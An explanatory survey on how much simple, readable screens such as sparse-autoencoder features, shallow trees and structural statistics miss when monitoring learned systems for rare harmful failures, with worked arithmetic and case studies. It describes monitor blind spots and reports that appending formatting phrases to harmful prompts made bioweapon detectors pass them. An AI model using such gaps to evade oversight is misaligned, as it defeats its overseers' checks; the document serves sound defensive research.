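# How much simple, readable screens miss when they look for rare failures in learned systems

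## What a readable screen is and how its reach is measured

A readable screen is a short rule that picks out, from the many things a machine-learning system does, the few that a person should look at. It is readable if a person can state what it measures and work out by hand why it flagged a given case. Learned systems, such as language models, image classifiers and robot controllers, get their behaviour from training on data rather than from written instructions. They usually work, but occasionally one fails and does harm, as when a language model explains how to spread a pathogen or a car's vision system overlooks a pedestrian. Nobody can read a million transcripts to find the hundred bad ones, so operators use a screen to flag some cases for review (or block them outright) and let the rest pass.

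### From one feature to a small tree

The smallest possible screen has one feature and one threshold. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train agents to walk to any chosen square of an 8-by-8 grid. A goal square counts as a failure, or "low-success", if the trained agent reaches it from too few starting squares. The feature is "local goal support", the fraction of squares next to the goal from which the agent steps onto it. Anyone can check this number by putting the agent on each neighbouring square and watching where it goes. The screen flags a goal if its local goal support is 0.5 or below. It flagged 92.9% of the low-success goals, and 92.1% of the goals it flagged were low-success.

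When support is zero, the rule cannot be wrong, because every route into the goal passes through a neighbouring square. When support is above zero, the rule can be wrong, because some well-supported goals still fail when an agent that starts far away gets stuck on another square or walks in a loop before it gets near the goal. These failures have a different cause, which a feature computed only from the goal's surroundings cannot detect.

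A language model computes its output through many intermediate numbers called activations, and a single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a few active features drawn from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Even when a feature appears to stand for a concept, it may not fire every time that concept is present. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those cases in which it does fire.

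A shallow decision tree can combine several features in a sequence of yes-or-no tests short enough to read, with at most about five in a row. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues show a tree of depth two for prompts about biological weapons. Its three SAE features fire on mentions of dangerous pathogens, on how to turn something into an aerosol, and on how to keep a pathogen viable. The thresholds are all close to zero, so each test effectively checks whether the feature fired at all. The team presented all this as preliminary work, comparable to a few minutes at a lab meeting. The same features could also form a rule set, a list of short conditions that flags a case if any one of them holds. For example, one condition could require the pathogen and aerosol features, and another the pathogen and viability features.

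The usual alternative to a readable screen is a probe, a small classifier trained directly on the activations. Bricken and colleagues used a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and converts it into a probability of harm. It takes little compute, but no short rule explains why it flagged one prompt and passed the next, so it is an opaque detector. A large neural network that scores whole transcripts is also opaque. Researchers often grade opaque detectors by AUC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random harmless case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

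### Why people want the rule to be short

Short rules are appealing partly because people can check them for mistakes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if 1% of them are mistyped, more than half of all forms contain an error. A model with three rules predicted re-arrest equally well using only a person's age and number of past crimes, both of which a defendant can verify in a minute. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, which Rudin suspects many judges do not know. If judges could read the rule, they could see the omission and object to it.

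Similarly, Bricken and colleagues noticed that one of the most heavily weighted SAE features in their bioweapon classifier fired on requests for academic formatting (a word count, italics for headings) and pushed the verdict towards "harmless". This pattern held in the synthetic training data but is useless as a general guide to who means harm. The team appended each of three such phrases to 300 harmful prompts, and both the classifier built on readable features and the probe on raw activations labelled nearly all of the 900 results harmless. Phrases chosen by inspecting the probe's own largest weights were far less effective. Both detectors therefore had the flaw, but the team found it through the readable features.

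Repair is harder to achieve. *Concept bottleneck* models first predict concepts that experts have named, then derive the answer from them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that Koh and colleagues' model of this kind graded knee arthritis from X-rays markedly better after domain experts corrected it, but adds that hand-picked concepts transfer poorly to other tasks and sometimes even to other datasets. When Bricken and colleagues deleted the formatting-cue feature and retrained, performance fell on several of the synthetic test sets but stayed level on the one they label "human", which is about what one would expect if the cue was only an artefact of the synthetic data.

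Whether a screen is readable also depends on who reads it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) distinguishes the engineer who debugs a deployed system from the clinician who must decide whether to override it and needs explanations in clinical terms. A feature such as local goal support is useful to a robotics engineer but not to a nurse.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an operator runs a language-model agent a million times, and one run in 10,000 ends in a harmful failure. A screen flags 90% of the failures and 1% of the harmless runs. Every measure of the screen's quality comes from four counts: failures flagged, failures missed, harmless runs flagged, and harmless runs not flagged.

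| | Failure | Harmless | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| **Passed** | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| **All runs** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

- Coverage, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of all failures that the screen flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 9,999 / 999,900 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are failures: 90 / 10,089 = 0.89%.
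- The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures: 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%.

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is a failure, then, although 90% and 1% both sound respectable. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flag needs 168 hours, about four working weeks, and meets a real failure roughly once every two hours. The other three rates fix precision completely:

precision = (coverage × base rate) / (coverage × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

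When failures are this rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising coverage to 100% only moves precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 leaves about 10 false alarms beside the 90 catches, which raises precision to 90%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection, the software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system and must fall to the order of one in 100,000, which may be unattainable.

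Some of this follows from arithmetic, and a better screen would not change it. If a stream holds 100 failures and a screen selects 10,089 runs from it, at least 99% of the selected runs are harmless, however well the screen ranks them. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, apply the same limit to medical diagnosis. The small language models they tested named the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. If a clinic endorses the model's answer in 10% of cases, at most 46% of those endorsements can be right, even with a perfect measure of confidence.

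The screen can still be useful despite its low precision. Failures are 89 times more common among the runs it flags than in the stream as a whole, and only about one in 99,000 of the runs it passes is a failure. Whether the screen is worth using depends on what happens to the flagged runs. If they go to a slower, more careful check, ten thousand runs may be manageable where a million were not. If the system blocks them instead, it wrongly refuses 9,999 people.

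Accuracy, the share of all cases that a screen sorts correctly, is not a useful measure here. The screen in the table sorts 989,991 runs correctly, or 99.0%. A screen that never flags anything sorts 999,900 correctly, or 99.99%, but catches no failures. Harmless runs outnumber failures by almost ten thousand to one, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the screen sorts harmless runs.

Precision also doesn't carry over from one setting to another, because it depends on how common failures are. On a test set in which half the cases are failures, the same screen has a precision of 98.9%. Coverage and the false-alarm rate don't change with the proportion of failures, as long as the failures and the harmless cases remain of the same kind. In the grid-world result, Dash's agents reached their goals only 44% of the time on average, so failing goals were common. If about half the goals counted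 as low-success, the reported figures imply a false-alarm rate near 8%. With failures at one in 10,000, the same rule would have a precision of about 0.1%.

Coverage is harder to measure than precision. An operator who reviews every flagged run can calculate precision from the top row of the table. Calculating coverage also requires the number of missed failures, and the 10 missed here are among 989,911 unflagged runs that nobody had a reason to review. Even if every failure were known, a coverage estimate based on 100 cases would have a wide confidence interval.

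### Three quantities with one name

"Coverage" means three different numbers, depending on the literature. The values below are for the screen in the table, assuming a flag makes the model withhold its answer.

| What coverage counts | Where the usage is common | Value for this screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all failures that the screen flags | Error analysis | 90% |
| Share of all cases to which a rule applies | Rule learning, explanation of models | 1.0% |
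| Share of all cases that the system answers | Selective prediction | 99.0% |

In rule learning, coverage is the share of cases that meet a rule's conditions, so it doesn't measure failures. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* gives the example of a rule about big, well-located houses. If 100 out of 1,000 houses fit that description, the rule's coverage is 10%, whatever it predicts about them. Work on explaining models uses the word in much the same way. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) looked for if-then rules that tell a person what a complex model will output. On a hospital-readmission dataset, a few simple rules covered 81% of the input space with high precision. That is a good result for explanation, but it doesn't mean the rules reach 81% of the model's errors, because the remaining 19% of the input space could contain every rare failure.

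The meaning of precision changes along with that of coverage. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines precision for such rules as the chance that the model gives the same output on similar inputs that satisfy the rule, so a rule can have perfect precision even when the model is wrong. According to the paper, each added condition shrinks the set of cases that fit the rule but makes it more reliable on those that remain. Screens face the same tradeoff, since adding an "and" condition can remove false alarms but can never catch more failures.

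Selective prediction is the practice of letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure. Coverage in this setting is the probability that the model does answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also calls it "participation", which is less ambiguous. High coverage in this sense means few flags, whereas a screen that looks for failures often has to raise many flags to reach high coverage.

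In error analysis, coverage is the share of all errors that fall in a given group, such as a cluster of images in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which calls it "error coverage". *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure for topics on which a language model goes wrong, and its results show that the measure means little on its own. A topic was marked as error-prone if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, every mathematics subject in one benchmark qualified, so together they covered 100% of the errors, and the resulting advice would be to avoid using the model for mathematics. For its successor GPT-4o, on a set of school maths problems, only one topic qualified, and it covered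 11.2% of the errors.

A rule that flags everything has full coverage, so a coverage figure needs a false-alarm rate beside it. Researchers disagree about how much coverage a short rule loses, compared with a more complex model, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and she is hopeful about images as well. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that for text and images, a model small enough to understand is usually less accurate. Transcripts and camera frames are text and images, and SAE features are an attempt to turn them into the structured, meaningful kind of data on which simple rules do well. It is still an open question how well this works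 for failures that occur once in 10,000 runs, and what share of them a simple rule can catch at a false-alarm rate reviewers can handle.

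## Choosing readable features and checking that they fire

If a rule's only feature is zero on a harmful transcript, as it is on most harmless ones, no threshold can separate that transcript from those harmless ones. The choice of features therefore limits how many harmful transcripts a rule can catch, however its threshold is tuned.

### Where readable features come from

The easiest features to obtain are attributes of the input, such as a defendant's age, the subject of a maths question or the length of a prompt. A screen can use them to block a case before the system runs. Most have an agreed meaning, although a person or a model has to assign a label like "topic". They carry no information about what the system did, so two identical prompts get the same flag even if the model refuses one and complies with the other.

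Records of the run, such as tool calls, error messages and output text, fill that gap. Most operators keep logs anyway, so using them takes little extra work, but a log entry appears only after the action it describes. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) make this complaint about the monitoring of agents, which are language models that call external tools to look things up, place trades or send messages. They also note that a check on a system's final state can miss a chain of read-only calls, because those calls change nothing. They sorted tool calls by keyword to create their own risk labels. Lookups were mostly low risk, bounded write operations were medium, and authentication, outbound communication and dangerous execution were high. Anyone can read such a list and dispute it, but whoever writes it decides what "high risk" means, and a dangerous tool with a harmless-sounding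 name could end up in the wrong tier.

Structural statistics, such as Dash's local goal support, describe a policy, the learned rule by which an agent picks its next action. Local goal support is trivial to measure in a simulator, but a similar check on a physical robot could be slow or unsafe. A formula defines the statistic, so there is nothing to interpret, but it is still unclear whether the statistic is related to the failures.

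SAE features usually take the most work. Someone must train the SAE unless a public one is available, as it is for some open models. Tatsat and Shater used public SAEs for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The features also have no names at first. To name one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report that a search of this kind over 320 million tokens (words or fragments of words) took nearly 14 GPU-hours, or just under five minutes for each of the 176 directions in activation space that shared the scan.

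Training produces an SAE feature and a language model then generates a tentative label for it, so nobody decides in advance what the feature means. The label is biased towards the strongest firings. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a model describe each feature from 16 top passages, then use the description to identify other passages on which the feature fires. It identified 71% of them overall but only 37% of those in the band with the weakest firings. A screen with thresholds near zero, like the bioweapon tree of Bricken and colleagues, also counts weak firings, so it will flag some cases that its labels do not describe.

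### What the firing cases hide

A feature may stay at zero on cases that fit its name perfectly, which matters more for coverage than firing on cases that don't fit. Looking at the cases where the feature fires can't reveal these misses. This is mainly a problem for SAE features and keyword lists, because an age or a local goal support has a value for every case.

Suppose requests for help with nerve agents make up one in 10,000 prompts, and a feature fires on 30% of those requests and on no other prompts. Someone who reads 20 prompts on which it fires will find 20 requests about nerve agents and label the feature "nerve agents". The other 70% of the requests are scattered among the prompts on which the feature doesn't fire, where they make up about 7 in 100,000. A reader who also checks 1,000 of those prompts has about a 7% chance of seeing even one miss. Reading the prompts on which a feature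 fires therefore shows its precision but not its sensitivity, which is the share of relevant prompts it catches.

Automated interpretability scores can also fail to reveal that a feature misses instances of its concept. Usually, a language model writes a description from passages where the feature fires, and a second model uses that description to predict whether the feature fires on new passages. If the non-firing passages are a random sample from a general corpus, hardly any will contain a rare concept, so a feature that misses most instances of it can still get an excellent score.

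### A test that writes new cases

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, get at the misses by making new cases. Their test has four steps.

1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model in sequences of 128. Whenever the feature fires, cut out the firing token with the ten tokens on either side. Keep 15 of these snippets, the ten strongest and five more drawn with a preference for strong firings.
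2. Show the 15 snippets to a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) and ask for ten new texts that share whatever the snippets share and vary only in the ways they vary. For a feature that fires on the word "resource" in programming text, one snippet asks about a resource folder in Java, and one generated text asks how to configure a resource directory in Python.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE, and check whether the feature fires on each.
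4. Divide the number of texts that fire the feature by the number of texts. The result is the sensitivity score.

The prompt does not describe the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the new texts less likely to fire the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 passed their filters. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. A builder who picks one clean-looking feature will probably get one that fires, but the bad ones look just as clean. Interpretability correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), and how often a feature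 fires in ordinary text hardly correlated with it at all.

Poor imitations by the language model don't explain most of the misses. Annotators judged 102 texts against a feature's real snippets without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to fire the feature "indistinguishable" from the real snippets, compared with 83% of genuine firing snippets. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated, and they rated every text written for some other feature as unrelated or weakly related. The samples are small and at least one annotator was an author, but the blinding limits bias. Poor imitations may explain some of the extreme cases. Eight of the interpretable features scored exactly zero, and for three of them the authors suspect that the key word came too early in the generated passage.

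Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get wider (have more features). Among 29 SAEs for the same layer, those with 65,000 features averaged 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million averaged 0.85 to 0.87. The decline persisted after a correction for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs that the team tried. This is a problem for screening, because wide SAEs have more room for the narrow, unusual concepts that rare failures tend to involve.

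The score is coarse because it rests on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 80% of suitable texts will get a perfect ten about one time in nine. More importantly, the test starts from snippets on which the feature already fires, so it measures sensitivity to what those snippets show, which may be narrower than the harm the builder has in mind. If a feature that looks like "requests for weapons" fires only on requests about bombs, all 15 snippets and the generated texts will be about bombs, and the score may be perfect.

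### Rare features

The test also leaves out features that fire rarely. It needs 15 snippets from 2 million tokens, or about 15,600 sequences, so a feature has to fire in roughly one sequence in a thousand. One that fires in one sequence in 10,000 would yield one or two snippets. Tian and colleagues suggest using a larger corpus, and about 19 million tokens would be enough for such a feature, provided the corpus contains the concept at all.

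A second filter removed far more features. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it still fired on at least 90% of its own shortened snippets, so that a miss on a new text would not merely reflect missing context. This excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs and 51% in the 65,000-feature ones. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 before this filter and 0.98 after it. The filter disproportionately removes features that depend on longer context. An agent's failure can build up over many steps, and a user can spread a harmful request over several messages, so the features that would detect such failures may well be among the untested ones.

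To study rare features, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text that makes a feature fire, given only the feature's direction in activation space. For comparison, they gave an ordinary language model 16 real passages on which the feature fires and asked it to write more. Each method had eight attempts at each of 492 features, which were divided into four groups by how often they fire in ordinary text.

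| At least one of eight texts fired the feature | Rarest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most common quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written from the direction alone | 62.4% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Texts written from 16 real passages | 84.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |

A larger sample of 1,998 features showed more precisely where the drop occurs. The texts written from the direction fired 42% of the features in the rarest tenth, 74% in the next tenth, and between 91% and 98% in each of the remaining tenths.

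These percentages are not sensitivities. A failure in the first row may mean only that the direction doesn't contain enough information for a writer to use, and the second row suggests that this is often the reason. The second row is closer to the test of Tian and colleagues but much more lenient, because one success in eight is enough. Even so, about 15% of the rarest features never fired.

Features tied to something that happens once in 10,000 runs could be rarer than any in either study. The features that the first method failed to make fire had fired a median of 2,760 times in a scan of 60.8 million tokens, or about 90 times per 2 million tokens, well above the minimum of 15 in the sensitivity test.

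The failure rate also depended on the kind of feature. It was 38% for features for a position in a template, 25% for lists and tables, and only 1.6% for topics. A screen for dangerous subject matter would mostly use the more reliable topic features, but a screen for malformed tool calls or odd formatting might not. Extra training on the difficult features did not help. One attempt fixed 26 features but broke 304 that had worked before.

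### Absorption and splitting

Some misses are caused by what Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A general feature doesn't fire on cases where a more specific feature does. They studied this using the first letter of a word, because a word's spelling always gives the right answer.

In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, is 0.81. It fires on many S-words but not on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" and "SHORT", fires instead. The model can spell "short", so it must represent the first letter somewhere. Feature 1085 contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510 has, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts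 with S" to the model's activations. Removing feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, while removing everything in the feature except its S-component had almost no effect.

Absorption happens because training pushes an SAE to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few active features as possible. An SAE could represent "short" with two features, one for its first letter and one for the word. If it instead folds the letter into the word's feature and leaves the general letter feature off, it gets the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only together with another, the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was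 present. They also found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested.

Harmful topics form hierarchies, as words starting with S do, so absorption could also affect a safety screen. A general "dangerous pathogen" feature might fire on a long list of obscure species but not on anthrax, because anthrax is common enough in text to have its own feature. This example is a guess that Chanin and colleagues did not test. If it is right, the screen would miss the best-known cases, which a builder is likely to assume it catches. The generated-text test might not reveal the problem either. If absorption affects 2% of the words that fit a concept, ten new texts, each containing one such word, will include no affected words about 80% of the time.

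Feature splitting is a milder problem. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and a rule that flags a word if either fires covers both forms of the letter. To detect a split, they trained a small classifier on the single best feature, added the next best, and looked for a jump in F1. *Tree SAE* (2026), which still relies on this first-letter test, gives the cut-off as 0.03. Absorption is harder to repair this way, because one general feature may have lost cases to a great many specific ones, each covering a few words.

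Newer designs such as Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem. They train nested groups of features, and each group has to reconstruct the activations without the later, more specific features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* reports much lower rates of absorption and splitting. But Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs too, so absorption probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

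### Scores against a known truth

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real language model represents, and first letters are a narrow substitute for one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 features they defined, with realistic correlations and hierarchies, so they knew exactly which features were present in each sample. They then trained SAEs of five designs and scored each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best.

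The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. That could mean 88% precision and 88% coverage, or 98% precision and 80% coverage. The balance depends largely on how many features an SAE allows to be active at once. Allowing more raises coverage and lowers precision, a pattern Chanin and colleagues had already seen with first letters in Gemma 2 2B. Anyone who chooses a ready-made SAE has therefore accepted some balance between misses and false alarms before setting a threshold. Simple probes trained with correct labels averaged 98.0% precision and 96.8% coverage, so the activations did contain the information the SAEs missed.

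Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a best case, because its artificial features are straight directions in activation space, as SAEs assume, and real concepts may not be. The average F1 also leaves out the worst misses, which are the true features with no SAE feature of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones, to mimic real language models, so at least three quarters of the true features are missed this way. A builder whose harmful concept is among them will find no clean feature for it, or one that mixes it with something else.

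Starting from the failures is safer. A builder can gather every known case of the harm, however it was found, and count how many make the candidate feature fire. This catches absorption, concepts with no feature, and features narrower than their names. Whether the feature keeps its meaning on another task needs a separate check. But if the failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, there may be only a few dozen known cases, and they include only failures that someone has already noticed.

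## Setting one threshold on one feature

Once a feature fires on many of the known failures, the builder has to decide how high its score must be before the screen flags a case. A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so the choice usually depends mainly on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle.

### From scores to a threshold

1. Compute the feature on a set of cases with known outcomes, both failures and harmless ones.
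2. Decide on the highest false-alarm rate that the reviewers can bear. If a system runs a million times a month and the reviewers have time for 1,000 flags, the rate is about 0.1%, because almost every run is harmless.
3. Sort the harmless cases by score and place the threshold so that 0.1% of them lie above it.
4. Count the share of failures that lie above the threshold. That share is the coverage.

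Step 3 needs many harmless cases but hardly any labelling. If one run in 10,000 fails, a random sample of 20,000 runs contains about two failures, so the builder can treat the whole sample as harmless. But only 20 of those runs will lie above the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.06% to 0.15%.

Step 4 needs failures, which are scarce. They should be different from the ones the builder used to pick the feature, because the feature that best fits fifty known failures will probably do worse on the next fifty.

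If a feature is usually zero, the builder has little choice of threshold. Suppose the feature fires on 1% of harmless cases. The builder can get a false-alarm rate below 1% by raising the threshold above zero, but the screen then misses the failures on which the feature fires weakly. No threshold gives a rate between 1% and 100%, because any threshold low enough to flag cases where the feature is zero flags every case.

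### Coverage as a sum over causes

Suppose that every failure has exactly one cause. Let *w*ₖ be the share of failures with cause *k*, and let *c*ₖ be the chance that the feature exceeds the threshold on such a failure. Out of *N* failures, *N* × *w*ₖ have cause *k*, and the screen flags about *N* × *w*ₖ × *c*ₖ of them. Adding up the causes and dividing by *N* gives

coverage = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ + …

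Here is an invented example with three causes.

| Cause | Share of failures | Chance that the threshold fires | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| C | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| **All** | **100%** | | **50.9%** |

The feature detects cause A very well, but the screen misses almost half of the failures. Improving the feature's detection of A can raise the share of failures caught by at most 2.5 percentage points.

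Lowering the threshold may not help much either. If the feature is unrelated to causes B and C, it exceeds any threshold about as often on those failures as on harmless cases. To reach 90% coverage, the screen would have to flag every A failure and 80% of the other failures, so it would also flag about 80% of harmless cases.

Coverage also depends on the mix of causes, which can change while the feature and threshold stay the same. If the developers fix cause A, then B makes up 60% of the remaining failures and C makes up 40%, and the screen's coverage falls to 6.8%. If the builder's labelled failures are nearly all of type A, perhaps because those are the easiest to notice, the measured coverage will be close to 95%, although the true figure for the original mix is 51%.

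### A favourable case: steering into a goal

The failures in Dash's grid worlds come close to having a single cause. Dash trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seeds on the open 8-by-8 grid, and tested each agent on all 64 goals. For each goal, the agent started once from each of the other 63 squares and had 16 steps to arrive. A goal counts as a failure if the agent reaches it from fewer than a quarter of those squares. About 666 of the 1,280 agent-goal pairs failed, or 52%.

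If local goal support (the share of neighbouring squares from which the agent steps onto the goal) is zero, failure is certain. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and during testing it always makes the same move from the same square. Let *f*(*s*) be the square it moves to from square *s* when its goal is *g*. Zero support means that *f*(*s*) ≠ *g* for every neighbour *s* of *g*. Suppose that an agent starting on another square first reaches *g* at step *t*. One step earlier it was on some square *s*ₜ₋₁, which must be a neighbour of *g* because each move covers only one square. Then *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁) = *g*, which contradicts zero support. The agent therefore never reaches *g*, however many steps it has.

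A screen that flags only goals with zero support therefore has perfect precision, and would even if failures were one in a million. But it catches only about a sixth of the failures, because support is positive if even one neighbouring square leads into the goal, and the agent may still fail from nearly everywhere else. Dash therefore also tried higher thresholds. A goal has two, three or four neighbours, so support can take only a few values. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and coverage and the number of failures.

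| Flag a goal if its support is at most | Coverage | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 32.0% | 98.6% | 0.5% |
| 1/3 | 61.1% | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| 1/2 | 92.9% | 92.1% | 8.6% |
| 2/3 | 97.3% | 83.9% | 20.2% |
| 3/4 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 26.9% |

The threshold of 1/2 looks best here because failures are so common. An operator who could tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate would have to set the threshold at 1/3, where coverage is 61%. If failures were rare, 61% would be the more realistic figure.

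The result held when Dash applied the same threshold of 1/2 to four variants, including a larger grid, a grid with walls and a narrow passage, and a different training method. Coverage stayed between 86.5% and 93.3%, and precision between 83.4% and 93.9%. Computing the statistic takes at most four single moves per goal, whereas a full test takes 63 runs of up to 16 steps.

At the threshold of 1/2, the screen missed about 47 failures. About 43 of these were goals with support above 1/2 but below 1, and only about four had full support. Dash constructs an extreme case in which every neighbour of the goal leads into it, but all the other squares lead to a trap (a square or loop that the agent never leaves). If the goal were in the middle of the 8-by-8 grid, the agent would then reach it from only four of the 63 starting squares (6%).

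Traps are common in the trained agents too, but a statistic about the goal's immediate surroundings still catches many failures, probably because big traps usually include those surroundings. Among goals with support of 1/2 or less, the largest trap captured 76% of all squares on average, compared with 7% among goals with full support. An agent that ends up in the same wrong place from three quarters of the grid probably does so from most of the goal's neighbours too, which makes support low even if the trap is far away.

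The guarantee at zero depends on the grid's rules. If the agent sometimes slipped sideways, it could accidentally enter a goal with zero support. If it could move diagonally, "next to the goal" would have to include more squares. Dash acknowledges that continuous spaces, random moves and camera input would require approximating the statistic, and nobody knows yet how much coverage that would lose.

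### An unfavourable case: the word "keys"

High coverage can also come from a quirk of the test set. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for SAE features that fire when OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small completes a simple sentence wrongly. Each of their 300 prompts named two people and stopped just before the recipient's name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary. The model got 61 of the prompts wrong.

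For each prompt, they recorded the activations of all 24,576 features in a public SAE for one of the model's later layers. They then ranked the features by the gap between their average activation on failures and on successes. The top feature, 17,491, fired on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. As a screen, it has a coverage of 69%, a precision of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. Even if these rates are accurate, the screen would be too weak for rare failures. If one prompt in 10,000 led to a failure, only about one in 180 flagged prompts would be a failure.

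A bigger problem is that the feature fired on the phrase "the keys" and hardly ever on anything else. Each prompt described one of eight objects changing hands, including a drink, a book and "the keys". The feature's public label mentions cryptographic keys, and an automatic check had given that label 96 points out of 100, but the prompts had nothing to do with cryptography. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts containing "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. These counts match the feature's own, so a text search for "the keys" would apparently have made the same screen without an SAE.

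In the sum over causes, prompts with "keys" account for 69% of the failures, and the feature fires on practically all of them. The other 31% add nothing to the sum. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the search on the 255 prompts without "keys", they found only five features with a statistically significant difference, down from 146, and no clear explanation for the remaining failures.

They then ran three checks on the feature, and all three are useful for judging a screen.

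The first was an ablation, which means removing the feature's contribution from the model's activations and running the model again. If the feature caused the failures, the model should have improved on the 45 "keys" prompts. Instead its accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The feature may be a by-product of reading the word, the failures may start in an earlier layer, or several features may cause them together, but the experiment doesn't show which. A screen can work even if its feature doesn't cause the failures, as long as the two keep occurring together. There is less reason to expect that when the cause is unknown.

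The second check was to generate the prompts again with different random seeds. Over five seeds (including the original), the model failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts, so the trouble with the word is real. But feature 17,491 came first in only one of the five runs. Three other features came first in the other four, and all three had been among the top five in the original ranking. A builder who used any of the other four seeds would have picked a different feature, and perhaps explained GPT-2's failures differently.

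In the third check, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the feature with larger sets of features and with a probe on the raw activations. Each detector was a logistic regression. They trained it on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out.

| Input to the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 features | 0.872 |
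| Top 50 features | 0.920 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 |

The next nine features add nothing to the first, which suggests that all ten respond to the same word. The AUC of 0.839 is close to what a pure "keys" detector would get. AUC is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, with ties counting as half, so it is also a sum over causes. The 69% of failures with "keys" score higher than nearly every success, and the other 31% tie with the successes. That gives 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.845.

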